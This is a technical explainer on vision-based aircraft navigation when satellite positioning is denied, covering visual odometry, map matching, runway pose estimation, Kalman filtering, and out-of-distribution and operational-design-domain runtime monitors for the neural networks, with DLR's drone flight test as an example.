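# Out-of-distribution detection and runtime monitoring for camera-based flight without satellite positioning

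## How aircraft navigate by camera when satellite positioning is lost

Most aircraft, crewed or uncrewed, find their position from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) such as GPS and Galileo. When the satellite signals are missing or false, an aircraft can navigate by camera instead. Software can track how the ground moves across the picture, compare the picture with stored satellite imagery, or measure the aircraft's position relative to a landmark of known dimensions, such as a runway. Neural networks now do much of this work. They perform well on images that resemble their training data, but on other images they can return a precise-looking position that is wrong by a wide margin. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, which watches the network's inputs, internal signals or outputs during flight and accepts or rejects its estimates. Many monitors rely on out-of-distribution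 (OOD) detection, the attempt to recognise images that differ from the network's training data.

### Why satellite signals fail

A GNSS receiver computes its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals arrive so weak that a modest transmitter on the ground can overpower them. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), a guide from the airline trade association IATA, distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Jamming masks the signal with noise, and crews usually notice at once because their systems stop receiving. Spoofing substitutes a counterfeit signal, so the receiver keeps reporting a position, sometimes with no cockpit warning that it is false. A third attack, meaconing, re-transmits genuine signals with a delay. Reception can also fail without an attacker, because solar storms and reflections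 from buildings can disrupt the signals and valley walls can block them. The term "GNSS-denied" covers all of these conditions.

Airlines that share flight data with IATA recorded 28.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA also found that receivers exposed to interference often needed more than 30 minutes to recover, so an aircraft may need backup navigation well past the jammed area. Interference also affects busy civil airspace, as in the disruption on 9 November 2026 reported in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026).

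An aircraft has to detect that GNSS has failed before it can switch to another source. In *GNSS-Denied Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Train García, de Frutos Carro and colleagues (2026) describe testing this with a 10 kg electric drone at Jammertest 2025, an event where the organisers broadcast real interference. The transmitters jammed the drone for five minutes and then sent counterfeit signals that placed it at one fixed point. The drone's navigation core, which continually compares the GNSS receiver with the other sensors, raised a spoofing warning and stopped using GNSS. The drone then kept to its route by matching camera images against stored views. The comparison between sensors protected the drone from false GNSS positions, but a separate monitor is needed to catch errors by the camera network.

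### Why inertial sensors drift

Nearly every aircraft carries accelerometers and gyroscopes, which no radio transmitter can jam. Software adds up the measured acceleration to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get position. Errors add up too, so a small constant error in acceleration becomes a steadily growing error in velocity and a position error that grows with the square of the elapsed time. Gyroscope errors have a similar effect, because a slight mistake about which way is down makes the software count part of gravity as the aircraft's own acceleration. Train García and colleagues put the error of their inertial solution at about 4% of the distance flown. Inertial sensors are excellent over seconds but poor over long flights, so the aircraft needs an external reference to correct them.

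### Visual odometry

Visual odometry estimates motion from one image to the next. The software picks out distinctive points in one frame, such as the corner of a roof, and finds the same points in the next. It then computes the camera movement that best explains how the points shifted, discarding matches that disagree with the majority. Adding up these movements gives the aircraft's estimated path.

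For a camera that points straight down at flat ground, once the software has removed the effect of rotation, the arithmetic is short. A point that shifts by $p$ pixels implies a movement over the ground of

$$d = \frac{h\,p}{f},$$

where $h$ is the height above ground and $f$ the focal length in pixels. At 500 m, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 40 pixels means 20 m of travel. The height has to come from another sensor, since a single camera cannot tell a small scene nearby from a large one far away. If the height is 5% too large, so is every step.

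Each step starts from the end of the previous one, so errors accumulate as drift, at around 1% of the distance flown in the system of Train García and colleagues. The method also needs enough light, and enough overlap between frames for them to share points. Open water is difficult because the movement of waves in the picture looks like movement of the aircraft.

Neural networks can take over choosing distinctive points and matching them between frames, but the camera's movement is usually still calculated from the matched points with ordinary geometry.

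### Map matching

Map matching finds an absolute position by comparing the camera image with stored imagery or terrain data. The software crops the stored satellite image around the aircraft's estimated position, corrects for the aircraft's tilt, and brings both images to the same scale. The scale depends on height, because a downward camera with viewing angle $\alpha$ at height $h$ covers a strip of ground $2h\tan(\alpha/2)$ wide. The software then finds the alignment that best matches the two images and reads the aircraft's coordinates off the map.

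In the design of Train García and colleagues, a network aligns the camera image with the map. One part extracts features from both pictures, another correlates them, and the last refines a homography, the 3×3 matrix that relates points on a flat surface in one picture to the same points in the other. The network does more here than in most visual odometry because it directly outputs the geometric relation between camera and map. Scaling the image beforehand and converting the result to coordinates afterwards take only ordinary calculation.

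On a 36 km flight, recorded and later processed on the ground, the map-matching position error stayed at 31 ± 9 m. Drift of 1% over the same distance would have reached 360 m. The paper also gives the map-matching error as 0.08% of the distance, but that percentage means little because the error does not grow with distance as long as good matches continue. Matching can fail if snow covers the fields, the light differs from that in the satellite image, or someone has built on the site. Desert and sea offer hardly anything to match. If the network matches the wrong field, the position estimate jumps there in a single step instead of drifting gradually.

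The same system includes two related methods. Template matching, which kept the drone navigating during the spoofing test, compares the view with images from an earlier overflight made with GNSS available, and it works at about half to twice the height of that flight. Terrain-referenced navigation compares a profile of altimeter readings with an elevation model and needs no camera. *Innovation*, a 2015 article by Calhoun, Raquet and Peterson, reports that early vision systems used terrain databases to correct inertial navigation occasionally.

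### Pose from known landmarks

Close to a runway an aircraft needs its full pose: position and orientation, six numbers in all. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, describe a typical landing chain. A network finds candidate runways in the image and marks four corners on each. A selection step keeps the candidate with the highest confidence, provided it clears a minimum. A geometric solver then looks for the pose from which the real corners, whose coordinates are on record, would appear where the network marked them:

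$$\min_{T} \sum_{i} \left\| y_i - \pi(X_i;\, T) \right\|^2.$$

Here $X_i$ is the surveyed position of corner $i$, $y_i$ is its marked position in the image, $T$ is the pose, and $\pi$ is the camera model that projects a point in the world into the image. This is the Perspective-n-Point (PnP) problem. The differences inside the sum are called residuals. Once the solver has finished, they show how closely the marked corners match the best-fitting view of the runway.

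Corner finding is the only learned step, but its errors carry through the solver into the pose estimate. On 1,000 landing images, Theau and Ducoffe obtained a median position error of 2.2% (about 70 m) when they gave the solver the true corners, and 5.9% (about 201 m) with the network's corners. The selection step can also make the estimated pose jump, because a small change in the image can make a different candidate the most confident one.

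Each runway corner supplies two numbers, so four corners give eight numbers for the six unknowns of the pose. The two extra numbers allow a consistency check. Three corners leave no extra numbers, and two are too few to determine the pose. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) points out that corners leave the frame late in the approach. It therefore uses a network that also finds the runway's edges and other lines, for solvers that accept both lines and points. The pose estimate also becomes more sensitive to small image errors at low altitude.

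A more radical design drops the solver and trains one network to estimate pose directly from the image. It is simple and fast, and it needs no list of surveyed points. But it produces no marked corners to project back into the image, so a monitor has less to check. Some designs fall in between, such as one by Balduzzi and colleagues whose network outputs the runway's vanishing point and the angles of its lines.

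| Method | Usually learned | Usually ordinary geometry | Result | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual odometry | Choosing and pairing image points | Camera movement from paired points | Change of position | Slow drift |
| Map matching | Comparing the image with the map, often the alignment too | Tilt and scale correction, conversion to coordinates | Absolute position | Sudden jump to a wrong place |
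| Landmark pose | Finding the landmark and its corners | PnP solver | Pose relative to the landmark | Misplaced corners, wrong landmark |
| Direct pose estimation | Everything from image to pose | Little or nothing | Pose | Plausible but wrong pose |

### How a Kalman filter combines the sources

No source is good enough alone, so the aircraft combines them, most often in a Kalman filter. The filter keeps a best estimate $x$ of position, velocity and orientation, and a covariance matrix $P$ that describes how uncertain the estimate is. It alternates between two steps.

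In the prediction step the filter moves the estimate forward using the inertial sensors and enlarges $P$, since inertial errors grow. In the update step a measurement $z$ arrives, for example a position from map matching. The filter compares $z$ with the value $Hx$ that it expected and corrects itself by part of the difference:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + K(z - Hx), \qquad K = PH^{\top}\left(HPH^{\top} + R\right)^{-1}.$$

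$R$ is the covariance of the measurement error, and the gain $K$ sets how much the measurement changes the filter's estimate. When $R$ is small, the filter treats the measurement as accurate and makes a large correction. Camera measurements depend nonlinearly on position, so practical systems use an extended Kalman filter, which approximates that relation by its tangent at the current estimate.

In a one-dimensional example, the inertial prediction has a standard deviation of 100 m and the map match one of 30 m. The gain is $100^2/(100^2+30^2)$, or about 0.92, and the filter's standard deviation after the update is 29 m. If the network matches the wrong field, 250 m from the predicted position, and the filter still assumes 30 m for the match, the estimate moves about 229 m towards the wrong field. The filter's standard deviation is still 29 m. Many filters have a gate, a simple monitor that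 discards measurements too far from the prediction. In this example, 250 m is only 2.4 standard deviations of the expected difference between prediction and measurement, so a gate set at three would accept the wrong match.

A Kalman filter's arithmetic is sound as long as its assumptions hold. It assumes Gaussian white noise of known variance, as Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. "White" means that the error at one moment carries no information about the error at the next. But a network that misreads a shadow will probably misread it again in the next frame, and the filter will treat the repeated error as independent evidence. The variance is also hard to know, since some images are much harder than others. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive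 Distributions*, address this by training extra network layers to predict a separate covariance for every runway corner. The layers learn these covariances from errors on the training data, so their predictions hold for conditions like those in training.

### Where the monitor sits

In its simplest form the whole chain reads:

**camera → network → monitor → navigation filter → flight control**

The network turns each camera image into an estimate, such as a set of corners or a map position. The monitor receives this estimate and, depending on its type, may also receive the raw image, the network's internal signals or the filter's own prediction. It computes an anomaly score, a number meant to rise as the estimate becomes less trustworthy, and compares it with a threshold. If the estimate passes, the filter uses it for an update; otherwise, the filter skips the update and continues on its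 inertial prediction, with growing uncertainty. Flight control receives the filter's output but not the image, so if an error gets past both the monitor and the filter, flight control acts on the wrong position as it would on any other.

In a landmark-based system, the PnP solver runs between the network and the filter, and a monitor can work before or after it. Valentin and colleagues use the solver to check whether the marked corners fit the known shape of the runway. They decided against relying only on the network's stated uncertainty because a network can be highly confident and severely wrong on images outside its training conditions.

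A monitor can fail by accepting an estimate with a hazardous error (a missed detection) or by rejecting a good estimate (a false alarm), and reducing one kind of failure tends to increase the other. In GNSS-denied flight, each false alarm discards a correction, and enough of them in a row return the aircraft to inertial drift. How long an aircraft can go without corrections depends on the rest of the system. *OPsCV*, a framework that combines learned inertial odometry with image-based fixes, maintained its performance on real flight data even when those fixes were sparse.

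### Camera navigation in flight in 2026

UAVOS and Mira Aerospace flew a camera navigation module called NAVAI at 16,000 m on a high-altitude, long-endurance unmanned aircraft, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Vision based navigation tested in GNSS denied conditions* (2026). NAVAI combines visual odometry with neural map matching and can take a fix from a single frame, which helps where terrain features are sparse. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Vision based navigation module targets GNSS degraded UAS operations* (2026) and GPS World's *UAVOS introduces NAVAI vision-based navigation module for GNSS-degraded UAS operations* both carried UAVOS's announcement, which describes a monitoring layer that checks image quality, gives each match a confidence score and rejects unreliable data. Operators on the ground can watch the matches and their confidence scores on a map. The announcements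 give no position error and no count of good or bad matches rejected, so they don't show how well the monitor works.

In a US Navy test, a drone flew mission tasks and landed on a pitching ship without GPS or pilot control, according to a Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division statement of 14 October, printed in Seapower Magazine as *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026). Software recognises the ship in camera images by its shape and visual cues, while other algorithms predict the rise and fall of the deck. For the landing, the drone's position relative to the deck matters more than its position on the Earth. The Navy said the software was ready for operational testing on fleet platforms, but it did not mention a monitor and gave no figures for landing error.

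The Naval Postgraduate School and the company Rhoman Aerospace tested visual odometry over the Pacific near San Clemente Island, off California, where open water offers few visual features to track. Łysoń (2026), in *Oślepili drona nad otwartym oceanem. Sześć godzin później wynik zaskoczył*, reported on 18 November that a ScanEagle drone had spent six hours in the air during these trials, with simulated loss of GPS and of the link to its operator. Rhoman puts the drift at under 0.5% of the distance flown, or less than 500 m after 100 km. The testers did not disclose how much of the six hours the drone flew without GPS, and Łysoń mentions no monitor on the visual estimates.

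## What it means for an image to be outside training conditions

An image can be outside a network's training conditions in several senses. The flight may have left the conditions that the designers specified, the image may look unlike the training images, or the network may produce a wrong output for the image. These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone, and a monitor for one can miss the others. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) put them in one framework by treating each as a question of whether the image belongs to a given set.

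### Operational design domain, training distribution and model scope

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed the learned component. In its *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the ODD as a list of operating parameters with a range and distribution for each. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain, which covers the whole system.

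Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, set separate limits for a test drone and for its network, which looks for people on a landing site. The drone may fly at up to 100 m and 15 m/s with its camera tilted by up to 45°. The network's operational design domain (ODD) covers only heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and tilts up to 10°. They based the network's limits on the available training data and engineering judgment. Other developers have had to improvise too, because EASA makes the ODD central but gives no further guidance on defining one, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

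Because the network receives images, Dario and colleagues translate the ODD, which describes a flight, into the set of all images that comply with its conditions.

The training distribution is harder to define. The in-distribution domain $D_{\text{ID}}$ contains every image that could have come from the same source as the training data, and any image outside it is OOD. But the training data are a finite collection of images, so they do not determine where $D_{\text{ID}}$ ends. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a set of small test photographs in steps and ran an image classifier on them. Its accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and finally 38%, but the training data do not determine at which step the images left $D_{\text{ID}}$.

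The model scope is the set of inputs that the network gets right. Guérin and colleagues define it for a network $f$ as

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$. A pose network never matches the true pose exactly, so for navigation the equality becomes a permitted error, $\|f(x) - \Omega(x)\| \le \varepsilon$. An estimate that is 20 m off may then be in scope for cruise and out of scope for landing. Retraining the network changes its scope even if the ODD stays the same. And nobody can map the scope completely, because that would take the true answer for every possible image.

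Dario and colleagues draw $D_{\text{ID}}$ inside the ODD, because developers should collect data to fit the specification. The model scope covers most of $D_{\text{ID}}$ and some of the ODD beyond it. This picture yields three kinds of threat and a type of monitor for each:

| Threat | Position of the image | Monitor | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD violation | Outside the ODD | ODD monitor | Flight data and image, against fixed rules |
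| OOD threat | Inside the ODD, outside $D_{\text{ID}}$ | OOD monitor | The input, against the training data |
| In-distribution error | Inside $D_{\text{ID}}$, outside the model scope | Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor | The network's internal signals or outputs |

These terms are used inconsistently. Many published "OOD detectors" measure anomalies in a network's internal signals. Dario and colleagues class these as out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors, since such an anomaly may come from the image or from the network's processing of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" to mean that the network's internal representation lacks the features its output normally depends on. Under that definition, a correct guess made without those features is out of scope, although Guérin's definition would count it as in scope.

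GNSS-denied flight makes ODD monitoring harder. Dario and colleagues check whether the aircraft is inside the permitted approach region, and suggest getting its position from GPS-like sensors. Without GNSS, the position has to come from inertial sensors or the camera system itself. If the camera system's estimate is wrong, the monitor can place the aircraft inside the ODD when it is outside.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, similarly group out-of-distribution inputs by cause, using the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD), while a rare European sign is inside it, but the developers may have collected too few examples. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because of how they trained it. More data would help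 with the rare sign but may not fix a failure caused by the training method.

### How far a real dataset departs from its specification

Dario and colleagues encountered the gap between specification and data when they used LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset of runway images. Its training set contains 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. Their operational design domain (ODD) for runway detection required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with standard markings, and an aircraft inside an approach cone. The cone runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, with limits on the aircraft's angular offset from the approach path and on its roll, pitch and yaw.

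Of the images, 7,868 (64%) met this specification. The count covers only the virtual camera's position relative to the cone, not image quality, because the dataset records no weather. Dario and colleagues removed the other 4,344 images before training, which is why $D_{\text{ID}}$ lies inside the ODD. An OOD monitor fitted to all 12,212 images could accept views from outside the cone as familiar, because its training data would have included such views.

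The specification can also change. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised the cone because the original allowed unrealistic landings. Five kilometres out, its ODD permits 30° of roll, while that of Dario and colleagues permits 10°, so an image taken in a 20° bank can meet the first specification but violate the second. The LARD 2.0 dataset has about 110,000 images from 260 busy airports, many with several runways.

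Bougacha and colleagues also label an "Extended ODD", a band just beyond the normal limits, and used it to test detection near the boundary. A detector with only in-ODD runways as training targets found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the band. A second detector, whose training targets also included the band's runways, found 7,808. Engineers choose where the ODD boundary lies, and performance did not collapse there.

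### Covariate and semantic shift

Images can depart from the training distribution in appearance or in content. In covariate shift, the scene is of a familiar kind but looks different, for example at dusk or through a noisy sensor. Hodge and colleagues describe this as a change in the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ while the relation $p(y \mid x)$ between an input and its correct answer stays the same. Fog fits this description only while the runway remains visible. Once fog hides the runway, the image no longer determines the pose, so $p(y \mid x)$ has changed too.

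LARD 2.0 comes close to a controlled test of covariate shift, because Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same camera poses with five image generators. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on images from the other four generators. Detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps, which both lay satellite pictures over terrain, transferred reasonably well to each other. The detector trained on all five performed best on average.

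Semantic shift changes what is in the picture. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of an overturned truck and of winter clothing seen by a pedestrian detector trained in summer. The paper uses "novelty" for objects that belong to no class the network has learned, whereas other researchers count these as semantic shift too. The difference matters for navigation because a runway with unusual markings still has a correct pose that a better network could find, whereas any runway pose estimated from a picture without a runway is wrong.

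The two shifts also require different monitors. Simple statistics such as brightness or saturation can reveal changes in appearance, but Dario and colleagues note that detecting changes in content takes a method complex enough to interpret the scene.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a network finds the runway correctly through fog. If the ODD excludes fog and the training images were all clear, the image is outside the ODD and outside $D_{\text{ID}}$, yet inside the model scope. This happens often. Under the heaviest synthetic fog, the network of Dario and colleagues still got about 71% of images right, and their OOD monitor rejected 94% of those correctly handled images. Their diagram omits correct answers outside the ODD because, they reason, the network should not receive such images. That is reasonable when the aircraft has another source of position, but if it has only inertial navigation,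 which drifts, it may badly need the rejected fixes.

A network can get an ordinary image wrong even when the image lies inside both the ODD and $D_{\text{ID}}$. A check for unfamiliarity is then no help, because the image is familiar. Training images are the clearest examples, since no images are more familiar to the network. Guérin and colleagues found that their classifier got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong.

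Two places that look alike pose a different problem. If places at positions $a$ and $b$ produce the same image $x$, a network that returns one position must return the same one for both. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|f(x) - a\| + \|f(x) - b\| \ge \|a - b\|,$$

so at one of the places the error is at least half the distance between them. For two identical-looking fields 250 m apart, that is at least 125 m, however good the training. The case also breaks the definition of model scope, which assumes that each image has a single true answer $\Omega(x)$. The definition works again if the input includes something that separates the places, such as a rough prior position. Parallel runways are a practical example: a network can mark the corners of the wrong runway perfectly. Bougacha and colleagues report that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

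The last case is a normal camera image compared with an outdated map. The camera shows a warehouse where the map still shows a field. Warehouses and fields are both common in the training data, so only the combination is unusual. The camera image $c$ and the map $m$ can each be likely while their joint probability $p(c, m)$ is very low, and a monitor that examines $c$ alone cannot detect this.

EASA's glossary defines a "novelty" (in a different sense from that of Ferreira and colleagues) as data that satisfy every existing ODD parameter but would fall outside the ODD if engineers added a parameter they had overlooked. Here, that parameter is how much the ground has changed since the map was made.

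Landmark-based systems have the same weakness, because they rely on stored runway coordinates. Bougacha and colleagues found that the coordinates in an open worldwide database were usually off by a few metres, and by more where airports had renewed the markings. If someone repaints a runway's markings 10 m further along, the solver will place the aircraft 10 m off even if the network finds all four corners correctly. The residuals stay small because the corners still form the same shape.

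### The argument for OOD detection

The case for using OOD detection as a safety monitor has two premises. Networks are reliable on familiar data, and a monitor can recognise familiar data. It follows, supposedly, that the estimates it accepts are reliable. With $E$ for an error, $A$ for an accepted estimate, $F$ for a familiar image and $\bar F$ for an unfamiliar one,

$$P(E \mid A) = P(E \mid F, A)\,P(F \mid A) + P(E \mid \bar F, A)\,P(\bar F \mid A).$$

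Reliability on familiar data would make $P(E \mid F, A)$ small, and good recognition would make $P(\bar F \mid A)$ small.

Guérin and colleagues tested whether networks are reliable enough on familiar data that rejecting every OOD image would catch their errors. They combined three standard sets of small photographs with 27 sets of OOD images and two network designs. Since they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a detector that rejected all of them and accepted the rest. Even for images of unknown classes, where the network is always wrong and the detector should do best, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more under covariate shift and deliberate attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

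The 7% figure does not apply to aircraft, both because the task was classification and because the figure depends on the mix of images in the test. Adding images of unknown classes adds errors that the detector is certain to catch. On a flight where every image is familiar, even a perfect OOD detector catches none of the network's errors.

Guérin and colleagues object that the boundary of $D_{\text{ID}}$, the familiar data, is ambiguous, so every test of an OOD detector depends on someone's choice of what counts as OOD. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) adds that developers can measure how often a detector rejects familiar data, but cannot measure in absolute terms how much unfamiliar data it would catch, because they have no representative sample of everything unfamiliar.

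Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors measure something other than membership of the training distribution. Some measure how far an image's features, as computed by the network, are from those of the training images. But training need not teach a network features that its task does not require. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard feature-distance score ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. By the same reasoning, a runway network that has never had to tell runways from straight roads may compute similar features for both.

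Other detectors use the network's uncertainty about its answer, but Li and colleagues show that this uncertainty can be high for a familiar but ambiguous image and low for an unfamiliar image that the network gets wrong.

The probability density of the training images is not enough to identify unfamiliar images reliably. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The values 3 and −3 are equally improbable as familiar data, so a density score is the same for both. But the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density, $e^{2x-2}$, is about 55 at 3 and 0.0003 at −3, so 3 is strong evidence of unfamiliar data and −3 is strong evidence of familiar data. To distinguish them, a detector needs information about the unfamiliar data, which developers usually lack.

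Most of these experiments used classifiers, whereas pose networks have no classes. The point about features should still apply, because a pose network also learns only features that help with its training task.

Guérin and colleagues propose judging monitors by the network errors they catch. The choice of measure changes the result. Of the six monitors they compared, the one that caught the largest share of errors did not have the same lead at catching OOD images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones, regardless of whether the images are OOD.

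### Why novelty is still a useful warning

Judging a monitor by the network's errors requires knowing the correct answers. Developers have these for labelled test images, but not for conditions in which nobody collected images, and an aircraft without GNSS has no true position against which to check an estimate. An unfamiliar image indicates that the evidence for the network's accuracy may no longer apply, though it does not prove that the network has made an error. Hodge and colleagues similarly argue that a safety case covers the conditions specified in the operational design domain (ODD), and that nobody can assume its guarantees hold outside them.

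A novelty check can also catch errors that a monitor of the network's internal signals misses. Under the heaviest synthetic noise, the network of Dario and colleagues got 82% of images wrong. A monitor of its internal signals caught only about 6% of those errors, while a check of simple image statistics rejected every image. That included the images the network got right, but there were so few of them that the loss was modest.

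Guérin and colleagues treat out-of-distribution (OOD) and out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection as two ways of evaluating a monitor, and note that most methods developed for OOD detection can detect errors without modification. The value of a novelty alarm then depends on how quickly errors increase as images become less familiar. In their brightness example, rejecting every image at the first step of brightening would discard about four correct answers for each error caught. At the last step, more than half of the rejected answers would be wrong. Errors can increase at a different rate with fog, noise or unfamiliar terrain, which is why Ferreira and colleagues want developers to test a monitor against every threat their safety analysis identifies.

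## Monitors that examine the image and the flight conditions

Some monitors use no information from the network. They compare the flight conditions with fixed limits, or the camera image with the training images, and they can reject a frame before the network processes it. Engineers can therefore add them to a network whose internal signals they cannot access. But such a monitor scores an image the same way whichever network receives it, even though haze may ruin one network's estimates and not another's.

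### Rules on height, speed, camera angle and location

The simplest monitor checks flight conditions against a list of limits. Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) set such limits for the people-detecting network on their test drone: a height of 20 to 50 m, a speed of up to 10 m/s and a tilt of up to 10°. Height matters because a person seen from 80 m covers about a quarter as many pixels as from 40 m. The drone also tilts whenever it accelerates or brakes, which changes the camera angle and therefore the person's outline in the image.

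The speed limit guards against motion blur. For a camera pointing straight down, the ground smears across

$$b = \frac{f\,v\,t}{h}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $v$ the speed, $t$ the exposure time and $h$ the height. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 2 milliseconds, flying at 10 m/s smears the image by 1 pixel at 20 m but only 0.4 pixels at 50 m. A single speed limit is therefore either too loose near the ground or too strict higher up. A limit on $v/h$ would fit the physics better, and EASA's definition of the operational design domain (ODD) allows for such dependencies.

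The location rule is a geofence, a virtual boundary on the map. DLR kept the drone over a small part of Cochstedt airfield with a uniform background, because grass, trees, streets and cars would make the network's task harder. The geofence relies on satellite positioning, so it loses its input in GNSS-denied flight.

These rules are easy to check and to explain to a pilot, but they don't check image quality, so a drone flying at 40 m with a dirty lens satisfies all of them.

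### Image statistics

Torens and colleagues interviewed experts on environment perception and chose four properties, each scaled from 0 to 1, to detect problems in the image itself.

The software measures brightness by converting the image to greyscale, averaging the pixel values and dividing by 255, the largest possible value. A low result suggests underexposure and a high one overexposure. It measures saturation by converting the image to a colour format that stores hue, saturation and value separately, averaging the saturation channel and dividing by 255. Haze tends to lower this number.

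The third property is entropy, a stand-in for contrast, which has no standard measure. The software counts how often each of the 256 grey levels occurs. If $p(i)$ is the share of pixels with grey level $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i)\,\log_2 p(i).$$

Entropy is largest when all grey levels are equally common, at $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits, so the software divides by 8. A flat grey image scores 0. Entropy is an imperfect stand-in for contrast, because an image that is half pure black and half pure white has the strongest possible contrast but an entropy of only 1 bit, or 0.125 after scaling.

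A Laplace filter detects edges by comparing each greyscale pixel with its immediate neighbours and giving a large value where the brightness changes abruptly. The edge score is the share of pixels with a filtered value of at least 25.

The next step is to decide which values are unusual. DLR computed each property for every training image and fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1:

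$$p(s) = \frac{s^{a-1}(1-s)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}.$$

The fitted numbers $a$ and $b$ set the curve's shape, and $B(a,b)$ makes the total probability 1. Engineers then choose a quantile, for example the value that only 1% of ordinary images fall below, and reject images beyond it. The cutoff lies in the tail of the curve, where there are few training images to check the fit against.

Several tests together reject more than each one alone. If four independent tests each reject 1% of ordinary images, the share that fails at least one is

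$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%.$$

If four independent tests each reject 1% of good images, together they reject about 3.9%. At 15 frames per second, the top speed of DLR's network, that is about 35 good frames a minute. To keep the total at 1%, each test could reject only about 0.25%. Real image properties are not independent, so four tests that each reject 1% could together reject anywhere from 1%, if they all reject the same images, to 4%, if no image fails more than one.

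Separate tests also miss unusual combinations. DLR therefore used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlations between properties into account. If $s$ is the list of an image's properties, $\mu$ their average over the training images and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the distance is

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}.$$

Suppose that entropy and edges have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images. An image two standard deviations above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, but one that is two above in entropy and two below in edges has a distance of 6.3, because that combination is rare in training. Separate tests with limits at three standard deviations would accept both images. The Mahalanobis distance works best when the training images form a single cluster. If half were taken over snow and half over forest, the average would lie between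 the two, and the monitor would treat an image near that average as ordinary even if it resembled neither.

These statistics measure almost nothing about what an image shows. Shuffling an image's pixels at random leaves its brightness, saturation and entropy the same. The edge score would change, but a straight road and a runway can easily match on all four properties. Adding more properties may help, but Hartmann, Rüter and Jünger (2025) point out in *Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved Image-Level Property Selection* that it is unclear which ones to add. They replaced expert choice with a selection process, and found that a monitor using the selected properties could filter out images that violated the ODD or lay outside the network's model scope.

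### DLR's flight test

In October 2022 Torens and colleagues flew a six-rotor drone twelve times along the same waypoints at Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people. The task was to detect people on a landing site, not to navigate. They varied height, speed and camera angle to collect images both inside and outside the limits.

| Flight | Height | Speed | Camera | Within the flight limits? |
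|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Yes |
| 3 | 20 m, with a 30 m leg | 5 m/s | Vertical | Yes |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | No, too fast |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | No, too high |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | No, too low |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45° forward, then 45° backward | No, too tilted |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | No, too low and too fast |
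| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical, tape on the lens | Yes |

Flight 1 had no mannequins, and from flight 7 onwards they stood in new positions. A power problem ended flight 7 after two minutes.

The camera recorded 6,993 images. The researchers picked 587 at random and labelled 684 objects in them by hand for the network to find. They counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the network's box and the hand-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the network finds.

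Over all 587 images, precision was 0.74 and recall was 0.51, so the network found about 350 of the 684 objects and made about 120 false detections. Precision and recall were higher on the images within the flight limits, at 0.96 and 0.87.

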